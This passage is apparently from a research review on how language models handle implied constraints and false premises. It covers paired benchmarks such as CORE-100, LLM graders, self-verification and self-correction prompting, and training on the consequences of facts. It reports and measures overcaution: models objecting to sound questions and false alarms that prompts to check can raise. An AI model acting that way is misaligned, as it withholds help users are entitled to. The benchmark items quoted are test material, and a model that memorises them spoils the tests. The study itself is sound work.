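Constraints of presence may be hardest because the wrong option can still be carried out. Someone can easily walk 50 metres to a car wash and find only on arrival that they need the car, whereas someone who sets off with a sofa notices the problem at once. Models also differed most on these constraints, from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

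Accuracy was 70.0% when the misleading detail was strong, such as a car wash outside the front door, and 84.3% when it was weak, such as a car wash two miles away. The higher accuracy does not show that models noticed the constraint more often, because a distance of two miles is already an ordinary reason to drive.

On average, the models were right 84.2% of the time when the constraint applied and 73.9% when it did not. GPT-OSS-120B came last on the first measure, with 70.6%, but scored 87.2% on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9% and 63.0%. Averaging the two measures gives 78.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.0% for Opus, so counting false alarms reverses their order.

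However, HOB's two versions often differ in more than the constraint, so a model could change its answer for an unrelated reason. The gift card rewrite, for example, also drops a road trip and adds a friend's birthday. On average, the two versions differ in length by about ten words.

### One hundred matched pairs

CORE-100 fixes this with 100 pairs of scenarios. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. In such a pair, the car might be in the user's driveway in one version and already at the car wash in the other. Five people judged each version. The team kept a pair only if at least four preferred one option with the constraint and at least four preferred the other without it. Two more people checked that nothing else had changed. The team also dropped scenarios with debatable constraints, such as whether a jeweller would replace a watch battery.

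Ten models then chose between two options, seven times for each version:

| | Chose the constrained option when the constraint applied (p_A) | Chose it when the constraint was gone (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 5.5 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 8.0 |
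| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 9.9 |

GPT-5.4, for example, has a selectivity of 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.610) / 2 = 80.5%. It would have scored 91.6%, which is 11.1 points higher, on a test with only the first version of each question. The other formula gives the same 11.1-point gap, which is half the difference between GPT-5.4's false alarm rate of 30.6% and its miss rate of 8.4%.

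All ten models scored higher when only missed constraints counted than when false alarms counted too, and nine were less selective than the human raters. Counting false alarms also changed the models' order. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would come first on a test that counted only misses, but it comes fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the constrained option in both versions. Llama 4 Scout usually switched correctly between versions in only 41 scenarios. In 39 it usually chose the constrained option in both, and in 19 it usually missed the constraint, choosing the other option in both.

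The models again did worst on presence constraints, satisfying them 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for the other kinds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied every presence constraint. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted. False alarms were about equally common for all five kinds of constraint, at 19–28%.

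Stating the constraint in each question raised Llama's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while adding an equally long clause that did not state it made no difference. Llama could evidently apply most of these constraints but often did not derive them itself. Instructions to reason or to list preconditions helped the models that received them much less, and hardly ever made them more selective.

The human score is probably too high, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios, and scenarios that divided people were left out. New raters would probably score somewhat lower, and some models could then match them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over people is also too small to mean much.

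Raters found the removed versions less natural than the originals, which may explain some of the false alarms. The two-option format also shows the model the right answer and rules out replies such as "drive if you're washing the car there, otherwise walk", so free replies could produce more misses or fewer false alarms.

Some models may also have learned the answer to the viral question. An IBM researcher told IBM Think that it no longer works as a test because "It's been learned." Learning the answer would raise p_A, but a model that has only learned to associate car washes with driving would also have a higher p_R, so selectivity corrects for part of the effect. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, so the results don't cover the strongest ones of late 2026.

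### When the grader makes the same mistake

Paired questions help only if the answers are graded correctly, and researchers often use another language model to grade them. The Carnegie Mellon team tested this kind of grading on 480 answers to CORE-100. They already knew the option chosen in each answer, so they could check the model's grades.

GPT-5.4 graded every answer twice, using different instructions each time. One set contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply, and with it GPT-5.4 graded all 480 answers correctly. The other set also described the scenario's constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even for versions from which the team had removed that constraint. With this set, GPT-5.4 graded all 360 answers correctly where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong where it did not.

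As the grader, GPT-5.4 accepted only one of 120 answers to questions without the constraint. It rejected walking because of the constraint, which those questions did not contain, and driving because that was not the listed answer. With such a grader, even a perfect model would appear to apply constraints everywhere. The HOB results are less likely to be affected by this error because the HOB grader was told when the constraint had been removed. Even so, two people who regraded a sample agreed with that grader on only 75% and 87% of the versions without the constraint, compared with 89–97% of the others.

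### Ability and readiness to object

Selectivity mixes two things that matter for a remedy. A model may be unable to tell the two cases apart, or it may be able to tell them apart but be too ready or too reluctant to respond. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate them with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study people deciding whether they had seen or heard something. It uses the hit rate H (how often the model responds when it should) and the false-alarm rate FA:

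sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a distance from 50% on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the cases apart. A positive c means it is biased against responding, and a negative c means it is biased towards responding.

Applying these formulas to CORE-100 helps explain GPT-5.4's low rank. Its hit rate of 91.6% and false-alarm rate of 30.6% give d′ = 1.89 and c = −0.44. GPT-OSS-120B has d′ = 1.86 and c = −0.21. The two models are almost equally good at distinguishing the versions, but GPT-5.4 chooses the constrained option more readily, which raises its false-alarm rate more than its hit rate.

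Dong and colleagues give a more extreme example from a test of whether models call an outside program when they should. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the program even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. An instruction to be more cautious about calling it might help Phi and would probably make Gemma worse.

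The FLIPACT test changes the right answer while keeping the required knowledge the same. One group of four questions asks whether to use each of two machines, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. All four questions need the same facts about the machines and rooms, so a model that answers only some of them correctly probably isn't missing a fact.

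Of 21 open models with reliable estimates, 18 were too reluctant to approve an action. Of two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters, one was too reluctant and the other too ready, so size does not determine readiness. Readiness also depends on the task, because a model's criterion on FLIPACT did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests.

Part of this reluctance was a preference for the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that four of 16 models favoured "No" regardless of what it meant. A test that asks models whether a premise is false should therefore also ask whether it is true.

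Most models were about as likely to approve a tool that helped as one that slightly overshot the goal and left the room no better off. Their approval depended on whether the tool pushed in the right direction, but hardly at all on how much it helped. Similarly, the models in Zhang's physics test got the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

### A benchmark made only of impossible requests

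Wu, Xue and colleagues (July 2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied the same kind of failure but included no sound requests for comparison. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests contain about six numbers each on average, which can prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it identifies the problem and declines to do the task.

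Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because they kept only requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote many that were too easy.

SaliTrap is harder to game than a simple test of refusal, because the model has to name the actual problem. But finding imaginary problems in sound requests would not lower a model's score. The results also differ sharply from those of CORE-100. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model there but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap, tenth out of 12. The selection of difficult requests probably explains much of the difference, as does the task. A model only has to pick the better of two options in CORE-100, while in SaliTrap it has to object to the request and refuse it.

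Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but suppress it. They took replies in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, then asked about the impossible fact by itself. More than 90% of the new replies were correct. This high rate is less surprising because the original replies had already identified the problem. The experiment did not cover replies that never mentioned the problem, where missing knowledge is most likely.

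Their compliance figures also depend on which replies they count. They report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases after recognizing the problem, but this leaves out the cases in which it recognized the problem and declined. If those cases are included, the published rates imply about 56%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure falls from 53.1% to about 17%.

### How common errors are

Balanced accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but most questions people ask are sound. Wang and colleagues found that about 130 of every 1,000 real questions to chatbots contain a false presupposition. If Gemini 3 Flash objected to 92% of those 130 questions and 26% of the other 870, as it did for people and places, it would catch 120 false presuppositions and challenge 226 sound questions, so about two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

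Other models miss many errors but raise few false alarms. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models flawed requests for recommendations, such as one for a large-print book when the catalogue did not list print sizes. Across 400 matched pairs of flawed and sound requests, the models detected 49.45% of the flawed ones and objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones. At those rates, a model would catch 64 of the 130 false presuppositions and challenge about five of the 870 sound questions.

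The first model has a balanced accuracy of 83% and the second 74%, but most users would probably prefer the second for everyday questions. For a patient asking about cancer treatment, a missed error can do much more harm than an unnecessary question, so the first model might be better. The comparison is only illustrative, because Gemini was given each presupposition on its own and told to judge it, while the models in RPCBench had to notice the flaw without being asked to look for one.

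## Prompts that tell a model to check

The easiest way to get a model to check what a claim implies is to tell it to in the prompt. This requires no retraining, and it directly addresses the first of the five steps, because the model no longer has to start the check unasked. Longer instructions can also help with later steps, for example by having the model write out a consequence of the claim before it answers. But instructions to check give the model no new facts, and they can lead it to object to sound claims as well as false ones.

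### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced a procedure in which one model does all the work:

1. Draft. The model answers the request as usual.
2. Plan. It rereads the request and the draft, and writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer. It answers those questions.
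4. Revise. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Suppose a user wants a caption for a drawing of Jane Austen taking the train to London in 1815 to see her publisher. The model drafts "Jane Austen travels to London by train in 1815 to discuss *Emma* with John Murray." It then plans two questions, "Who published *Emma*?" and "When did London's first railway open?", and answers them with John Murray and 1836. The first answer matches the draft, but the second puts the railway's opening 21 years after the trip. The model replaces the train with a coach and explains the change to the user.

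With a plain prompt, the model would have written the caption without checking it. The procedure makes the model look for claims to test and turn each fact into a direct question, which models answer well. It still depends on choosing the right questions. If the questions cover only who published *Emma* and whether Austen visited London in 1815, every answer agrees with the draft and the train stays in the caption.

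The checking questions can also miss a false premise because they test the draft, not the request. The caption happens to repeat the user's mistake, so they can test it. In the grandmother example, the draft would be a list of interview questions, which may contain no factual statements to test.

### Answering the questions apart from the draft

A language model continues the text in front of it. If that text already puts Austen on a train, an answer that fits the train becomes more likely. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore varied what the model could see while it answered its own questions. They used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, and asked it for lists (such as politicians born in Boston) and short biographies:

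| Version | Correct entries in lists | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9% |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29% | 60.8% |
| Questions answered together, without the draft | 36% | not tested |
| Each question answered alone, without the draft | 32% | 63.7% |
| The same, plus a separate comparison with the draft | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks. Separating the questions from one another made no clear difference to the lists, which came from only 56 requests. Making the comparison a separate step produced the largest gain in the biographies, which suggests that the model often had the right answer but did not apply it to the draft.

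Only about 17% of the names in the model's draft lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. So it often listed people as natives of a city when it could have given their real birthplaces.

That 70% also roughly predicts how much the procedure can achieve. The average draft list had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. If the model judges 70% of each kind correctly, it keeps 0.41 correct names and 0.89 wrong ones, so 32% of the remaining names are correct. When the model answered each question separately, it kept 0.38 correct names and 0.79 wrong ones, so 32% were again correct. The procedure removed most of the wrong names but also about a third of the correct ones.

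The form of the question also matters. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final entries were correct when the model wrote open questions to check its answers, and 19% when it wrote yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. "Did Jane Austen take the train to London?" is therefore a worse check than "When did London's first railway open?"

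A model can make mistakes when it compares the answers with the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with a draft that dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845 and a check answer that dates its secession from Mexico to 1836. Both dates are right, because Texas was independent for the nine years in between. A model that followed this example would wrongly report a contradiction.

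Later work suggests another reason to keep the draft out of view. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave 14 open models identical errors, either as their own output or as text from outside. The models often corrected the errors in outside text but not in their own, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Inserting a marker of doubt such as "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models could evidently correct most of these errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where it looks like someone else's, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

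These prompts don't help when the model's stored fact is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong draft if it has no outside data.

### Working backwards from an answer

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) have a model check its conclusion against the conditions it came from. The model produces several candidate answers. The researchers add each candidate to the problem as a statement, hide one of the original numbers, and have the model work it out. They repeat this for the other numbers and choose the candidate that lets the model recover them most often.

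Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The candidate answers are 18 and 2. To check them, the model treats Jackie's number as unknown and recalculates it from each answer. An answer of 18 gives her 8 + 18 = 26 apples, which doesn't match the problem, while 2 gives her the correct 10. For problems without numbers, the model instead judges whether the conditions and the conclusion can all be true together.

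Having a version of GPT-3 check its answers raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. A weaker version gained only 0.1 points. When the stronger version already took a majority vote among its answers, checking added 0.3 points, so majority voting alone gave most of the benefit.

Working backwards also assumes the problem's conditions are true, so it is unsuitable for detecting false premises. In the problem where Jones has 14 items and the question adds an invented price of $3, the answer of $42 passes the check because 42 / 3 = 14 and 42 / 14 = 3. The check confirms that the arithmetic is consistent with the invented price.

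### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, several research groups reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that much of this improvement came from how the experiments were set up. They tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which the model reviews its first answer without documents, tools or hints about whether that answer was right.

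Some of the earlier experiments used the answer key to stop a model's review of its own answer as soon as the answer was correct, so the review could fix wrong answers but could not change right ones. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, one round of review cut the score to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round without the key, and to 89.0% after a second.

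Other gains arose because the instructions for the first attempt were poor. In a task that required using a given set of words, the review prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%. They also found that having copies of a model debate a maths problem did no better than taking a majority vote among the same number of answers.

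Their explanation was that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking a model to review an answer also suggests that the answer may be wrong, which can make the model more likely to choose another plausible option.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. Models revised their answers well when they had reliable feedback, but prompting alone rarely produced it. No study had fairly shown that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. The survey gives Chain-of-Verification as an example, because a list of politicians can be checked one name and birthplace at a time.

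An implication check only partly fits that exception. A model can easily recall the date of London's first railway, but a request for a caption doesn't indicate how to break the task into the right questions.

### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support a narrower claim than either side made in 2023, that a model can notice an error partway through a solution even if it gains little from reviewing a finished answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of open models. The models often corrected the errors as they continued, including models without special training for long reasoning.

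In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that differed in how easy the answers were to check. The easiest to check was setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution is hard, but testing one only requires putting the values into the formula. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's score on this task from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. It changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

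On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stronger models gained less, partly because they had fewer errors to correct. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with other uses of the same extra computation, such as a majority vote, so one of the objections from 2023 still applies.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted the repaired and spoiled answers separately. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Whether it helps depends on three numbers:

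change in accuracy = (1 − a) × R − a × H

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones.

Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of about 26 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. The break-even starting score is a = R / (R + H), or about 65%, where R is the share of wrong answers corrected and H is the share of right answers made wrong. A starting score of 17.4% is unusually low for this model on school maths, so some of the gain may have come from a poor first attempt, as Huang and colleagues had warned.

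Zhang also gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to reconsider their answers to the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least, while wordings that pushed harder for a change led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

### Telling a model to look for false assumptions

The same arithmetic applies to false premises, because most questions don't contain one. For *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner took 120 questions with false premises and 120 without false premises from CREPE, a set of real forum questions, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. With a plain prompt, the model openly challenged none of the questions. Wagner then added an instruction to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering.

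The model now challenged 74% of the false-premise questions, but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it challenged one sound question by claiming that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although Neosporin is an antibiotic ointment.

If a quarter of 1,000 questions have a false premise, as in CREPE, the model would correctly challenge 0.74 × 250 = 185 and wrongly challenge 0.57 × 750 ≈ 428. The share of its challenges that are deserved is

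185 / (185 + 428) ≈ 30%

Challenges made at random would be justified 25% of the time, so the instruction made the model much more willing to object but only slightly better at choosing when. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false-premise questions and 78% of the sound ones, so only about 24% of its challenges would be justified.

A model can rightly challenge a premise and still correct it wrongly. An automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed Llama's correction in 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises. At that rate, about 98 of its 613 challenges, or 16%, would both target a false premise and give a confirmed correction. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the comparison can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

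### Letting a probe decide when to check

Wagner's repair uses a probe trained on other CREPE questions to score each new question from the model's hidden state. The model is then told to look for false assumptions in the most suspect questions, about 35% of the total, and gets the plain prompt for the rest.

| When Llama gets the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged | Deserved challenges, if a quarter of questions are unsound |
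|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 30% |
| For a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| When the probe selects the question | 42% | 14% | 50% |

Using the instruction less often, at random, reduces the number of challenges without making them better. The probe cuts false alarms to a quarter of their previous rate while keeping more than half of the correct challenges.

Precision usually means the share of challenges that are deserved. The probe raises it from 30% to 50% in this calculation and from 56% to 75% on the trial's evenly balanced questions, which is less than the rough tripling Wagner reports. Sensitivity, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, rises from about 0.5 to 0.9.

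More than half of the false premises still go unchallenged. The method also requires access to the hidden states and a set of labelled questions, so a company could build it into its own model, but a user could not use it on a commercial chatbot.

Zhang tried a similar idea for self-correction, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when it revised selectively. But on the cause-and-effect questions, always revising raised a larger Qwen model's score by 28 points, and selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang calls the selective revision results exploratory.

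### Listing preconditions first

Both procedures above start from an answer or a suspicion. A simpler approach is to have the model write down what its goal requires before it answers. For the car wash question, one requirement is that the car be at the car wash.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on the matched pairs of CORE-100. They tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. These are the changes in selectivity:

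| | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Li and colleagues had registered these 12 comparisons before running the tests. Only one showed a statistically reliable improvement, the 0.041 gain for DeepSeek R1, which was already among the most selective models. Six of the 12 changes were negative.

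Telling a model to list conditions can do harm. With GPT-5.4, the instruction left accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied, but raised false alarms by 4.9 points when the constraint was absent. A model that has listed everything that could matter may well treat more of it as binding.

An instruction to imagine that the most important resource was missing had a far worse effect on DeepSeek R1. Its false alarms rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where the constraint applied hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would have shown no harm.

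A higher overall score can also hide that an instruction made a model worse at noticing constraints. On the team's earlier HOB test, an instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score on questions where a constraint applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, while its score on questions without the constraint rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

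### Reasoning before the answer

This kind of prompt had its most striking success on the car wash question. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a framework from job-interview coaching called STAR, in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result, in that order. When the prompt only told the model to act as an expert adviser, it chose driving in none of 20 runs. When Jo added STAR, it chose driving in 17 of 20.

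Facts about the user helped much less than STAR. When the prompt replaced STAR with details such as the car being parked in the user's driveway, the model was right in 6 of 20 runs. When the prompt included both, it was right in 19.

The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct replies, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must make the trip, recommending walking would contradict what it wrote.

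In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same short prompt worked in all 100 runs on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then tested STAR inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real interview-coaching product. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions in the longer prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the STAR steps, worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The check was correct, but a user who read only the first line would have got the wrong answer.

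The order of the reply is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30–60 words. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so some of the perfect score may be due to the newer model. Because both studies scored only the question whose answer is "drive", STAR may just have made the model favour driving.

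Madiraju found a similar drawback when he told Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that it correctly labelled REJECT fell from 30% to 5%.

Madiraju cautions that this result comes from one prompt on one model. It differs from Yang and Wang's result on engineering problems, where a better-worded status helped models reject flawed problems. Those models were much stronger, and they could also work through the problem before choosing a label, whereas Gemma had to choose before writing any reasoning.

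### When an instruction is enough

An instruction to check works best when the model can already tell true claims from false ones but does not do so unprompted. Before relying on such an instruction, a developer can give it to the model with matched true and false claims and measure how well the model separates them (d′). When Gemini 3 Flash judged presuppositions one at a time, its d′ was about 2.0 for people and places but only about 1.0 in medicine. For Llama with Wagner's instruction, d′ was about 0.5.

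These figures come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide, but the two cases need different remedies. A model with a d′ of 2.0 can tell false claims from true ones well enough for a prompt to help. With a d′ of 0.5, a stronger instruction mostly produces more objections, to true claims as well as false ones. Such a model first needs better information, from a search engine or a probe.

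The most reliable prompt for the Austen caption would be to ask directly whether she could have taken a train in 1815. But a user who thinks to ask that has already identified what needs checking. Users who see nothing wrong with the train need the model's help most, and a general instruction to check the caption leaves the model to work out what to test.

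## Training a model on the consequences of facts

A developer could do some of the checking during training. If a model had already learned that nobody took a train to London before 1836, it would have less to work out when a user asked for the caption about Jane Austen's journey.

The usual way to add facts to an existing model is fine-tuning, or training it further on a small set of texts. But a model can learn a new fact this way without learning what follows from it.

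### Edited facts and their ripple effects

Researchers first measured this problem in models they had edited. Knowledge editing adjusts a model's weights to change one fact, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. That change should also affect other answers, such as which country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called these changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them.

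The scores cover only successful edits and test questions the model could answer before the edit. Three editing methods still averaged just 38–66% across the models tested. Those averages include easy questions, such as whether an edit about the musician Prince also holds under his full name. When the question combined the new fact with another one, GPT-2 scored 14–39%, depending on the method and which fact came first.

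The edits often damaged related knowledge without updating it. In a sample of failures after edits with a method called ROME, three models repeated the old answer only 20–27% of the time. Otherwise they gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or wrote something like "unknown". Stating the new fact in the prompt worked much better than editing, by an average of 29 points for LLaMA. The model could often work out a consequence of a fact stated in the prompt, but not of one edited into its weights.

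*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger failure with longer chains. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Before any edits, the model GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of such multi-hop questions. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the same questions, which depended on those facts. Having it write out its reasoning raised that to 19.9%.

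Some of the original 40.5% may have come from direct associations, such as those learned from frequent mentions of "the Prime Minister's wife, Carrie Johnson". Editing who holds the office leaves these associations in place.

Fine-tuning on new facts has the same weakness in newer models. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six small open models facts about biomedicine and academic research. The models recalled 97–99.8% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that chained two of them. They correctly answered 77–98% of the questions that asked what two facts had in common. Those questions are easier partly because the models had already memorized the answer as part of each fact.

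Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another. This adds no information, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on chained biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. The 50.4% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. The network evidently stored many of the necessary facts, but not in the layers that could use them. The researchers also trained the middle layers to represent an entity more as the deeper layers do, which nearly doubled a Qwen model's accuracy on chained questions.

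### Deductive Closure Training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, proposed deriving some of those consequences in advance and training the model on them. The model itself does most of the work:

1. Choose a seed statement. It can come from a trusted source, from a developer who wants to change a fact, or from the model.
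2. Have the model write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true, including the seed.
4. Label every statement true or false, choosing the most probable combination that is consistent. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. If the seed is false, the others can be either.
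5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

The probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its labels. In the paper's example, the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and one implication is "The UK is famous for country music". Suppose the model also writes the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States", and gives the three statements probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. Taken one at a time, it would accept both the seed and its contradiction. The best consistent combinations are:

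seed true, implication true, contradiction false: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012

seed false, implication false, contradiction true: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288

The second is 24 times as probable, so the algorithm rejects the seed, and the model trains on the American origin instead. This resembles BeliefBank's solver, except that training stores the result in the model's weights.

The outcome reverses if a developer supplies the seed as an edit, because the algorithm then treats the seed as true and trains the model on country music's British origin and its implications. The seed in this example is false because tests of editing mostly use deliberately false facts. Another implication is that country music and the steam train come from the same country, which combines the new fact with the model's existing knowledge that the steam train is British.

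Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Comparison | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether claims are true, with no outside data | 71.7% (prompting) | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE questions after 100 edits | 6.7% (fine-tuning on the edits) | 18.9% |
| MQuAKE questions after 1,000 edits | 4.1% (fine-tuning on the edits) | 15.4% |
| Naming a celebrity when given the parent, after learning who the celebrity's parent is | 2.2% (fine-tuning on the facts) | 48.3% |

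Consequences contributed little to the first gain. Training only on seed statements that the model had written and judged likely to be true gave 80.0%, which is not reliably different from the 83.5% with consequences included. But the model also became more consistent. When given two similar claims with opposite answers, such as that Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland, it accepted both 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%.

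The last row concerns a well-known failure. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". In Deductive Closure Training, the model itself wrote the reversed statement for 22% of the parent facts. Training on those statements may have helped it reverse other facts.

The implications were often guesses. The researchers read a sample from the MQuAKE experiments and judged that only 30–36% followed strictly from the edit, although 69–78% were plausible. One edit linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model inferred that he was born in Finland. Even the implication in the country music example does not strictly follow, because a country can invent a style of music without being famous for it. A model that trains on such statements may later use them to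 reject a true claim.

### Study material that models write for themselves

Later researchers studied what kind of text best teaches a model to use a new fact. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and one question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 equals. The answer is 28.

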